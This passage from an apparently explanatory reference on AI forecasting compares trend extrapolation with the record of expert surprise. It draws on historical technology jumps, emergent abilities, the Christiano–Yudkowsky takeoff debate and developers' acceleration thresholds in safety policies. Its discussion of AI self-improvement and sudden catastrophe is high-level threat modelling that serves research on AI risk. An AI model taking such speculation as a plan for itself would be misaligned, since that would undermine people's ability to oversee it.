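| Events responsible | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

There are fewer events than jumps because one event can break several related trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, broke three separate trends in the height of structures, and the Great Eastern broke two in the size of ships.

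The average trend had one robust jump of a century or more per 1,000 years. AI Impacts calculated the rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, so a trend with a short record counts as much as one that goes back to antiquity. Pooling all the years gives only about one jump per 5,000 years, because a few series begin with thousands of years of poor data. Large robust jumps are rare, but they account for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

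Changes of slope also seem common. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, though she calls this a quick count that someone should check.

### Why the counts are a loose upper bound

AI Impacts picked topics where its researchers or members of the public suspected a jump, and in 2015 it offered a bounty for suggestions. A random set of technologies would presumably contain fewer jumps, so 32% is best read as an upper limit on the share of trends with a large robust jump. The limit is rough because the researchers searched some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

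The number of jumps also depends on the kind of metric. The 16 trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the length of a bridge, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Four of the ten events behind the large robust jumps concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The totals would have been much lower if the list had included fewer ships, towers and ocean crossings.

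In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, he thought 19 had progressed discontinuously, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample).

Sempere then assumed that a closer study would confirm a third of the big jumps as large and robust, which leaves 4 technologies in 50, or 8%. For technologies with a big jump, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. That is a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying the two percentages gives a chance of roughly 0.1% a year for a technology chosen at random, the same as AI Impacts' average.

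The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sempere judged the jumps by eye, and his assumption of one third is close to AI Impacts' 32%. A commenter who described AI Impacts' selection process thought 8% reasonable but perhaps too high. Of eight topics that both investigations covered, AI Impacts had confirmed jumps in three, all large and robust. The commenter also noted that Sempere's list mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms, and a broad field has more places for a jump to occur.

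Only two of AI Impacts' 38 trends concern AI (image recognition and chess), and neither had a jump of ten years' progress. This is very weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. If each AI trend had a 53% chance of such a jump, the average for trends in the study, there would be a 22% chance that neither had one. The chess record covers 34 years, and at 0.1% a year the chance of a large robust jump in that time is about 3%.

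### How often have AI milestones surprised experts?

AI Impacts' study has no matching count of surprises, but surveys provide some of this information for AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey from six years earlier, in which 352 AI researchers forecast 32 milestones, and concluded that their forecasts, taken together, looked "just right".

In August 2023, Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Experts can be badly wrong about the part of AI that suddenly matters most and still be well calibrated about AI as a whole, because in a summary of 32 milestones, the ones that arrive late offset the ones that arrive early. At the time of Asterisk's article, for example, no AI had mastered laundry folding or the video game Angry Birds.

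Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay on the site's own forecasts, covers nine fields. It reports a surprise in programming and the video game StarCraft, and a partial one in image generation. It reports no surprise in protein folding, poker or Winograd schemas (a test of common sense in language), and leaves the other three undecided.

The three negative answers reflect gaps in the record. Metaculus asked its protein question too late to register any surprise. Its poker question expired two years before the breakthrough, and the organisers cancelled the Winograd contest. The StarCraft surprise was mild. The crowd's forecast date was 18 months away before the match, and six months away when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional in January 2019. The essay warns against turning its tally into a rate.

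### The AI cases compared

The next table sorts the AI cases from the earlier sections. "Yes" under surprise means that an informed person had made a forecast that proved far too late or gave the outcome a low probability. "No record" means that no such forecast is known, even if people were astonished afterwards. A jump is a lead of at least three years, a much lower threshold than AI Impacts uses. The baseline counts as too short if it has only one or two earlier results.

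| Case | Surprise | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought beats a chess grandmaster, 1988 | Yes | None |
| Deep Blue beats the chess champion, 1997 | No | None |
| Deep Rybka 3 in computer chess, 2008 | No record | Jump |
| AlexNet and image recognition, 2012 | No record | Baseline too short |
| Speech recognition, to 2016 | No record | Baseline too short |
| AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017 | Yes | Jump |
| Academic groups in protein structure prediction, 2016 | No record | Change of slope |
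| AlphaFold, 2018 | No record | None |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Yes | Jump |
| Score of 50% on the MATH benchmark, 2022 | Yes | Baseline too short |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Yes | Baseline too short |
| Training cost of DeepSeek's V3, 2024 | No record | None |
| Epoch AI's index of general capability, 2024 | No record | Change of slope |

The table leaves out the results for Claude Mythos Preview and the possible second acceleration since late 2025, because a few more data points could change how they should be classified.

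Of the 13 cases, five have a recorded expert surprise, one has forecasts that were roughly right, and seven have no usable forecasts. The measured trend shows a jump in three cases, a change of slope in two and no break in four, and in the other four the baseline is too short to tell. Only four cases have a clear result for both surprise and trend. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 surprised experts and broke a trend, Deep Thought surprised experts without breaking a trend, and Deep Blue did neither.

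The table has too few cases to estimate how often surprises come with a trend break. Two of the three surprises with a usable baseline did, but even if those three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 9% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because the cases are in the table mainly because they are famous. Benchmarks that improved on schedule are rarely written about, and the table includes no AI milestones that people expected early and are still waiting for.

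Ten of the 13 cases also involve neural networks, so an expert who doubted them could have been wrong many times for one reason. The count also depends on how one divides the cases. Protein structure prediction fills three rows but could just as well fill one. Whether AlphaFold 2 counts as a jump depends on a short and uneven baseline. The surprises over Deep Thought and AlphaFold 2 are each based on one person's forecast.

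No case combines a break with forecasts that saw it coming. This may be partly because people tend to remember the striking errors.

### Surprise without a break

Regular progress can surprise people because they have not looked at the record. Deep Thought is the clearest case, since the chess ratings that led up to it were available and Kasparov's forecast ignored them. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Brundage likewise argued that breakthroughs in AI generally would seem more surprising than they should because so few people were modelling trends carefully.

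A steady trend can shock everyone outside the field, because most people have no reason to follow it. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* made this point well, arguing that a smooth curve means little if only a tiny group of researchers watched it, and asking whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. The commenter concluded that the idea of continuity is almost useless for thinking about risks from AI, which seems too strong because a smooth curve at least makes a warning possible.

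Some participants in the same discussion wondered whether GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was a jump. It had 175 billion parameters (adjustable connections), about ten times as many as the largest earlier model, which Microsoft had introduced four months before. Other participants replied that error in predicting text had continued to fall with size much as it had in earlier models, and the charts in OpenAI's paper seemed to support them. One participant was surprised anyway because GPT-3 had passed a personal threshold of being "scarily good", which can happen at any point on a smooth trend.

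Forecasters who know the record may still trust their intuition over it. Levy's trend line for chess was three years off, but a date he gave later was 17 years off. Brundage cites forecasting research in which models predicted better than intuition, and quantitative forecasts of technology were generally more accurate than qualitative ones. He was therefore not surprised that AlphaGo surprised experts.

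Forecasters sometimes have only intuition to rely on, however. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extending trends works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but much worse for tasks it cannot do at all. A score that has been near zero for years shows no trend to extend. Forecasters faced this problem in 2022 when they made predictions about AI winning gold at the maths olympiad.

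The third cause of such surprises is that people judge machines against themselves. In the invented board game from the start of this reference, programs gain 50 points a year and reach the champion's rating of 2,500 at the end of 2030. Suppose a strong amateur is rated 2,300, which programs reach four years earlier, at the end of 2026. Although the programs' ratings rise at a constant rate, an amateur who tries one every few years would win easily for decades, then find it a good opponent, then hear that it had beaten the champion.

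Brundage suspects that human players occupy a "fairly small band" of possible skill levels. Changing the hardware alone was enough to move AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He adds that if DeepMind had begun ten or twenty years later, with the same methods and better computers, programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. He had noticed a similar pattern in old Atari games, where programs were close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016 their average score was about six times the human one.

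The whole human range is sometimes wide, though. In Go, programs needed more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the best player, according to Grace. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives about 49 years for chess. The programs crossed only the upper end of the range quickly, and ranks also lie closer together there. This explains why people who compared programs with professionals were surprised, but not why anyone who had followed the programs since beginner level would be.

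People tend to make a similar mistake with famous inventions, assuming they must have produced a jump in the trend. Penicillin did not produce one in American deaths from syphilis. The steepest fall in deaths began slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely, and penicillin seems to have been not much more effective than the previous drug, though far less unpleasant to take. Grace thinks that an innovation's importance and its discontinuity are only loosely related.

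### Breaks that people could have foreseen

A forecaster can also anticipate a jump by tracking more than one trend. The best example is the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. The table lists these speeds and the jumps that AI Impacts found in them.

| Year | Means of transport | Speed in knots | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus' second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
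| 1884 | The steamship Oregon | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Converted bomber, first non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor airliner | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation airliner | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7, the first intercontinental missile | About 10,000 | About 500 |

The jump of 1919 came when aeroplanes gained the range to cross. Missiles are an even better example, because physics fixed the minimum size of their jump. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown stone. If it has only just enough speed to cover a distance R, it leaves at an angle of 45 degrees, and its average speed over the ground is

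speed = √(g × R ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. For a crossing of 1,600 miles, the formula gives about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's estimate of 7,000. Aircraft were then crossing at roughly 300 knots. The first missile with enough range therefore had to be more than twenty times as fast as anything before it, and no slower version could have come first to soften the step.

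This did not make a jump inevitable, since aeroplanes might have reached such speeds first if they had improved much faster or rockets had improved much more slowly. But Grace argues that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have seen it rising faster than that of aeroplanes and predicted a jump for the date when rockets gained the necessary range. Nobody could have predicted the jump from past crossing times alone.

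An invented example shows how the jump arises. An established method holds a record of 100 points and gains 2 a year. A new method starts at 20 points and gains 20 a year, but the record's rules exclude it until year 8, perhaps because it is too expensive or unreliable before then.

| Year | Established method | New method | Years ahead if the new method always counts | Years ahead if it counts from year 8 |
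|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 108 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 110 | 120 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 112 | 140 | 14 | 0 |
| 7 | 114 | 160 | 23 | 0 |
| 8 | 116 | 180 | 32 | 32 |

In year 8, the record jumps from 114 to 180, when the trend predicts 116. The 64-point difference equals 32 years of progress at the old rate. Without the admission rule, the record would have started to climb steeply in year 5 and reached the same 32-year lead over the trend in four steps. The rule turned a change of slope into a jump, although each method's rate of progress stayed constant.

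Anyone who knew both trend lines and the admission date could have predicted the 180-year jump by extending the lines. In practice, the date is hard to predict. The specialists who thought a large company could speed up computer Go had in effect seen a second line, but they did not know when a company would make the effort.

Sometimes the surprise and the trend break come at different times. In the 1980s, physicists understood the leading theory of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, to rule them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found one that worked at around that temperature, and it was a ceramic, a very unexpected material. Grace considers this discovery surprising mainly for theoretical reasons, since it was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend. The robust jump came a year later, when a related ceramic worked at over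 90 kelvin and put the record 140 years ahead of the trend. By then the first discovery had set off a search through similar materials, so there was less reason to be surprised by the larger break.

### Why steady gains can look sudden

All-or-nothing tests can make the same kind of steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The next table assumes that the system's error rate per step halves every year.

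| Year | Steps done correctly | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 1.25 | 28% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 0.63 | 53% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 0.31 | 73% |

On a logarithmic scale, the errors fall in a straight line with no break. Someone who sees only whether tasks are completed would call the system useless in year 0, but three years later it would complete more than half of them. Success rates were even closer to zero in earlier years, so a longer record of completed tasks would look like a long plateau followed by a breakthrough.

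The example assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never detects one. A system that can check and repair its own work would need less reliability at each step. Gaining that ability could produce a real jump in completed tasks without much change in the reliability of single steps.

METR measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, which removes much of the apparent suddenness. On the assumptions above, that length is about 7 steps at 90% reliability per step and 69 steps at 99%. It roughly doubles each time the error rate halves, so it grows at a steady rate while the share of completed tasks seems to jump. A forecaster who had both series would not be surprised by the jump.

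### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about this effect since 2022, mostly in relation to model size rather than time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. Many readers concluded that nobody could forecast what larger models would do.

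Rylan Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A benchmark that demands an exact answer reports only how often a model's hidden level of performance, Z, exceeds a pass mark, τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes this as

score = P(Z > τ)

A model can improve smoothly while its score stays near zero and then jumps. When Schaeffer and his co-authors used measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigned to the right answer, many of the jumps disappeared. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) says that Schaeffer's group accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

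Later work partly supports them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 sets of training text in which such continuous measures made results on five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable. The predictions came from small models that used 0.01% of the target models' computing power. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions a different explanation, that larger models get predictably better at learning from the examples in a prompt.

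Other results do not fit the scoring explanation. Du and colleagues found that on certain tasks, abilities appear once a model's error in predicting its training text falls below a threshold, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt shifts during training that persist when the researchers measure probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, but the same models' performance was stable on ten common datasets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

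Even a real threshold in size or training does not have to break a trend over time. Whether the record jumps depends on how much successive models differ in size and whether anyone publishes results for models in between. Outsiders see only the finished model, so they cannot tell whether an ability appeared abruptly halfway through training. If the developer releases its next model a year later and ten times larger, gradual and abrupt improvement can produce the same two data points.

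## Which of the two is the better guide to future AI gains?

Extending a trend is the better way to predict where a measured capability will stand in a year or two. Researchers have measured how far such predictions usually miss, and past surprises don't provide a rate of progress. But extending a trend doesn't show when it will break. The record of expert surprise helps forecasters judge how wide a forecast's range should be and how well prepared people will be.

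### The case for trends

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that technologies advance predictably once many people work on them and a lot of money depends on them. A slightly worse version of a valuable product is usually easier to build and almost as valuable, so somebody builds it first. On this view, AlphaGo could leap ahead because computer Go had attracted little investment. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects far fewer leaps like AlphaGo's if AI attracts trillions of dollars.

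He also made a testable prediction that world output, which was then doubling about every 25 years, would double within four years before it first doubled within one. He still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Brundage bases his claim that models predict better than intuition on research he had surveyed in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015). In that paper he also proposed tracking several separate records, such as the best results on modest and on massive hardware. Under this scheme, AlphaGo on its largest cluster would have started a new record for large projects without breaking the record for small ones.

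Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested extrapolation against experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared forecasts from various earlier years for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Their models used either Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, or Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The models' ranges included the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to those costs.

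Extrapolation was more accurate than expert forecasts, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because policy and market forces had changed the energy sector.

Forecasts from models can also be unreliable. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most energy-economy models have overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how fast it would spread. The paper instead extrapolates costs using a method that researchers had already tested on historical data from more than 50 technologies.

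### How large is the error of an extended trend?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the records of 53 technologies to derive the distribution of forecast errors. They treated cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that its logarithm changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. They then repeatedly picked a past date, extended the trend from the data before it, and compared the forecast with the actual costs. After they rescaled the errors, those for many different technologies and time horizons fitted a single distribution.

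In the simplest version of such a model, the shocks in different years are unrelated, and the expected squared error of a forecast is

K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further the line extends. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the formula) in multiples of K.

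| Years ahead | Trend based on 5 yearly changes | Trend based on 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

Most AI series are short, so the column for five changes is the relevant one. It is too favourable, because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same five changes, which doubles the expected squared error measured against the estimated K. Farmer and Lafond's model also allows consecutive shocks to be correlated, and the errors grow even faster if one good year tends to follow another.

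Comparing several trend lines is of limited help because their errors can be related. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, argues that independent trends in computing power, benchmark scores and task length can raise confidence when they agree. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law predicts too much or too little, Wright's law usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount. AI measures that share models and benchmarks are also likely to err together.

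### Tests on AI benchmarks

Nobody seems to have compared expert forecasts with trend extrapolation on AI benchmarks alone. The closest test is the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median of all the forecasts was no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, though most of the questions were about other subjects.

AI benchmarks are harder to extrapolate than costs because scores have a ceiling. The 2026 review reports that the record on MMLU rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. A straight line through these two values passes 100% in 2025. An S-shaped curve avoids this problem but may still be inaccurate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* fitted one to a model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a language benchmark, during early training. The curve overshot the later results, with a typical error of 11 percentage points. That test covers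 the training of a single model, so it is weak evidence about progress from year to year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates the trend in capability itself, which has no ceiling. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would gain 1.65 units in the three years to October 2028. The researchers call this extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend. At the slower rate of 0.42 units a year, which they got from a longer baseline, the gain would be 1.26 units.

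Changes to the benchmarks are another source of error. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the time horizons of seven AI systems on the old and new versions of METR's test. On logarithmic scales, the new horizons rise 1.206 times as steeply as the old ones (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). If one model's horizon was ten times another's on the old tasks, it would be about 16 times as long on the new ones. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell by a similar factor between versions, from 109 days to 89. In a forecast that starts on one version and ends on the other, this difference would look like faster progress. Costa concludes that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a test as well as about a curve.

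### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's examples on the grounds that anyone who likes smooth graphs can find an industry that has one, and he suspected that people choose the metric after they know the outcome. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every case they could find, and asked for examples of sudden impact other than nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' historical study partly supports Christiano. Its researchers were looking for jumps, yet almost half of their 38 trends had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The objection is also weaker against forecasts that people make now. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon already exist, so nobody can select them after seeing the results of 2027, although both organisations can still change the tasks.

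Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that their dispute stems partly from how they see artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky sees it as an innovation, like the first aeroplane or the first atomic bomb, while Christiano sees it as the product of a whole industry. Yudkowsky argued that world output is smooth because it is the sum of many smaller things, and that a single invention need not behave like the sum. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

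Christiano answered that innovations rarely matter much at first. The Wright brothers' plane had to improve a lot before it mattered, and as it improved, building planes became an industry. He conceded that the atomic bomb was close to an exception, but said that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country with about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He thought deep learning already looked like an industry whose growth was becoming more predictable.

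The evidence since 2021 favours Christiano so far. Investment in AI has grown enormously, and the broad measures of capability have changed slope without making a ten-year jump. However, Alexander points out that Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects the same until a sudden catastrophe, so their predictions match until then. A few more years of steady growth would therefore not settle the matter.

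Yudkowsky treats intelligence as a special case largely because of evolution. Animals had been evolving for some 500 million years when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, and only one of the two lines built spaceships. Alexander calculates that the same share of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave large gains in those abilities unused, whereas AI companies would not because they profit from such gains. AI Impacts makes the same point and adds that humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that humans are still proof that a small design change can bring many abilities at once. That seems right, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether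 AI developers would find the gains all at once.

The hardest objection to answer is that a smooth trend in a metric does not show how a model's abilities will change. In an online discussion that Alexander quotes, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a program predicts text. The blogger Gwern replied that the score did not indicate the level at which a model would become useful. Yudkowsky compared the gradualist argument to a "shell game", in which someone points to a smooth line and then promises that quite different abilities will improve smoothly too.

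Christiano said he was happy to predict jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and that if these were the wrong measures, Yudkowsky should propose better ones. This is a good reply for any ability that people can measure in advance, but it doesn't help with one that matters only above a threshold nobody has located. For example, forecasters can use a trend in text prediction to predict when an AI system will reach a certain score, but not when one will be able to design a new weapon.

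Yudkowsky also used a nuclear chain reaction to argue that small changes can have abrupt effects. Suppose each neutron produces on average 0.999 new ones. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of the original. With 1.001 new ones, it grows about 22,000-fold. A graph of the multiplication factor would show a change of only 0.2%. He expects something similar when AI systems begin to improve themselves.

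Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is excellent at it. He imagined AI output doubling once a year for several years, then in six months, then in three. Anyone following the trend would see the slope change. But if each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the doublings after the change would fit into a single year, so even this gradual version leaves little time to react. AI Impacts doubts that the feedback loop would become that fast, because positive feedback is common and rarely speeds up enough to dominate everything else.

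### What surprise adds to a forecast

Expert forecasts of technology are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside the stated ranges, according to Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*. A record of such misses can be used to correct the next forecast. For example, if only half of all outcomes fell inside an expert's 90% ranges, and her errors followed a normal distribution centred on her forecasts, the ranges should have been about 2.4 times as wide.

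When the misses are all in one direction, the centre of the forecast needs to move as well. The cost of wind power, for example, fell far more in the five years after a 2015 survey of experts than they had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the earlier survey predicted. If they had only widened the old range in both directions, they would also have given more weight to high costs, against the evidence.

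The four best-known AI misses of the 2022 tournament were also all underestimates. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, four independent ones would all err in the same direction one time in eight. But these four misses all came from better language models, so they justify only a moderate shift towards expecting faster progress on similar benchmarks. They justify almost no shift for hydrogen or carbon capture, where the same forecasters expected too much.

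Surprise also indicates how unprepared institutions will be, even when the trend holds. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, revised its doubling time for the length of cybersecurity tasks from eight months to 4.7. Suppose a government needs defences ready before that length has doubled three more times. It would have 24 months on the first estimate but only about 14 on the second. If it had planned on the first, it would have ten months less than it expected, even if progress had followed a perfectly regular curve.

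Noticing a trend doesn't guarantee a response either. Yudkowsky observed in 2021 that Covid spread in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. Raemon, a commenter Alexander quotes, similarly thinks gradual progress may be more frightening than a sudden leap, because the situation may keep changing before anyone can carry out a plan. Alexander's article ends by advising people to prepare for both gradual and sudden progress.

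Surprise can't show how fast AI is progressing, or whether it is speeding up. Suppose a score rises by 10 points every year and forecasters always expect 6. They are surprised every year, although the rate never changes. If the rate then doubles in the same year that they start expecting 20, they are no longer surprised. Repeated surprises are a good reason to check the metrics, but only the metrics can show whether the trend has broken.

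### Do jumps lead to faster growth?

A jump may be a warning that the trend is about to steepen. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She wrote that if the relationship is real, a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but cautioned that this was a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

Her figure shows how often a change of rate came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump wants to know how often a change of rate follows. Of the 20 trends with at least one jump of ten years or more, 14 (70%) had a jump that coincided with a change of rate. However, those 20 trends contained 88 jumps. If only one jump in each of the 14 trends coincided with a change of rate, then as few as 16% of jumps did.

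The connection may come partly from how researchers measure progress. When records are years apart, the first value after growth speeds up already includes several years of faster growth, so it looks like a jump.

Progress sped up after some jumps but not after others. The intensity of artificial light grew by about half a per cent a year until a jump around 1943, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. But after the Great Eastern, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. In AI, AlphaGo's first jump led to three more within two years, while computer chess stayed close to its earlier trend despite the jump of 2008. A jump is therefore a reason to raise the forecast for the following years, though by much less than 14 out of 15 implies.

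### Trend breaks as safety thresholds

AI developers have begun to write measured acceleration into their safety policies. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording that three companies use for AI systems that automate AI research.

| Developer | Acceleration required | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
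| OpenAI, April 2025 | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" progress | Historical rates |

Anthropic says twice the rate means two years' worth of progress in one year. Doubling its researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress.

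A year of progress at twice the normal rate yields one extra year's worth of progress. Three months at five times the normal rate yield the same extra amount, since they bring 15 months' worth of progress. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold of five times the trend for at least three months. They measure a company's rate of progress as the gain between two of its leading models divided by the time between their releases.

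The baseline has to stay fixed for such a rule to work. Suppose progress becomes 50% faster every year. Each year is then only 1.5 times as fast as the year before, so a fivefold rule that compares consecutive years never triggers. Measured against a fixed first year, progress is about 5.1 times as fast after four years, and the rule triggers. Anterola and colleagues therefore want to fix the baseline period, and suggest either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone.

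The choice between these periods can decide the result. In their example, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline, from two Claude models released about a year apart, is 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as the baseline and stayed below the threshold. Epoch AI's public index rose by only 8.3 points a year before April 2024. Measured against that rate, progress would have been 5.3 times as fast and crossed the threshold. Anthropic warns that the two indexes are not directly comparable, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the rule is to the choice of baseline.

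The rule is also sensitive to errors in the scores. Over 134 days, a two-point error in the gain changes the yearly rate by about 5.4 points, or a third of the baseline. A company could avoid the threshold by delaying a release, and Anterola and colleagues suggest external audits in case one does.

Anthropic's own baseline, the rate at which the company would have progressed without AI, avoids the choice of years, but nobody can measure it. METR's figures for Anthropic, a 1.9-fold speedup of which AI caused perhaps 80%, allow a rough estimate. If AI had contributed nothing before October 2025, progress without it would now be about 1.2 times the old rate, and the actual rate would be 1.6 times the rate without AI, short of double. At the top of METR's confidence interval, a 2.8-fold speedup, the same calculation gives just over double. Any earlier help from AI would raise both ratios.

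All these rules rely on past gains. Developers achieved the measured gain before the new model could help them, so the model's own effect on research appears only in later models. Anterola and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a minimum that every company could adopt. A company that needs a year to strengthen its security would have to start before the threshold is crossed, which requires a forecast.

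### An illustrative forecast

A forecast can combine a trend with the possibility of a jump. The numbers here are invented. A benchmark score rises by 10 points a year, and each year there is a 10% chance of a jump worth three extra years of progress. An ordinary year therefore brings 10 points and a year with a jump brings 40. The expected gain is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 points

The most likely gain in a year is 10 points, with a one-in-ten chance of 40. The expected gain is therefore 13 points, though no single year brings exactly that. Reporting only the expected gain hides the possible 40-point gain, the outcome that most needs preparation.

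| Years ahead | Gain without a jump | Expected gain | Chance of at least one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 10% |
| 3 | 30 | 39 | 27% |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 41% |

Suppose an AI system becomes dangerous once it has gained 60 points. The trend alone gives six years to prepare. But one jump in the first three years would bring the gain to 60 by the end of the third year, so there is a 27% chance of having three years or less to prepare.

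The forecast should also change after a jump. If there is a 50% chance that the underlying rate has doubled, and later jumps grow in proportion, the expected gain for the following year rises from 13 points to 19.5.

The 10% chance is the least well-supported number, because the AI record is too short to establish it. Computer chess had one jump equal to at least three years of progress in 34 years of ratings, or about 3% a year. At that rate, the expected gain for one year falls to 10.9 points, and the chance of reaching the dangerous level within three years falls to 9%.
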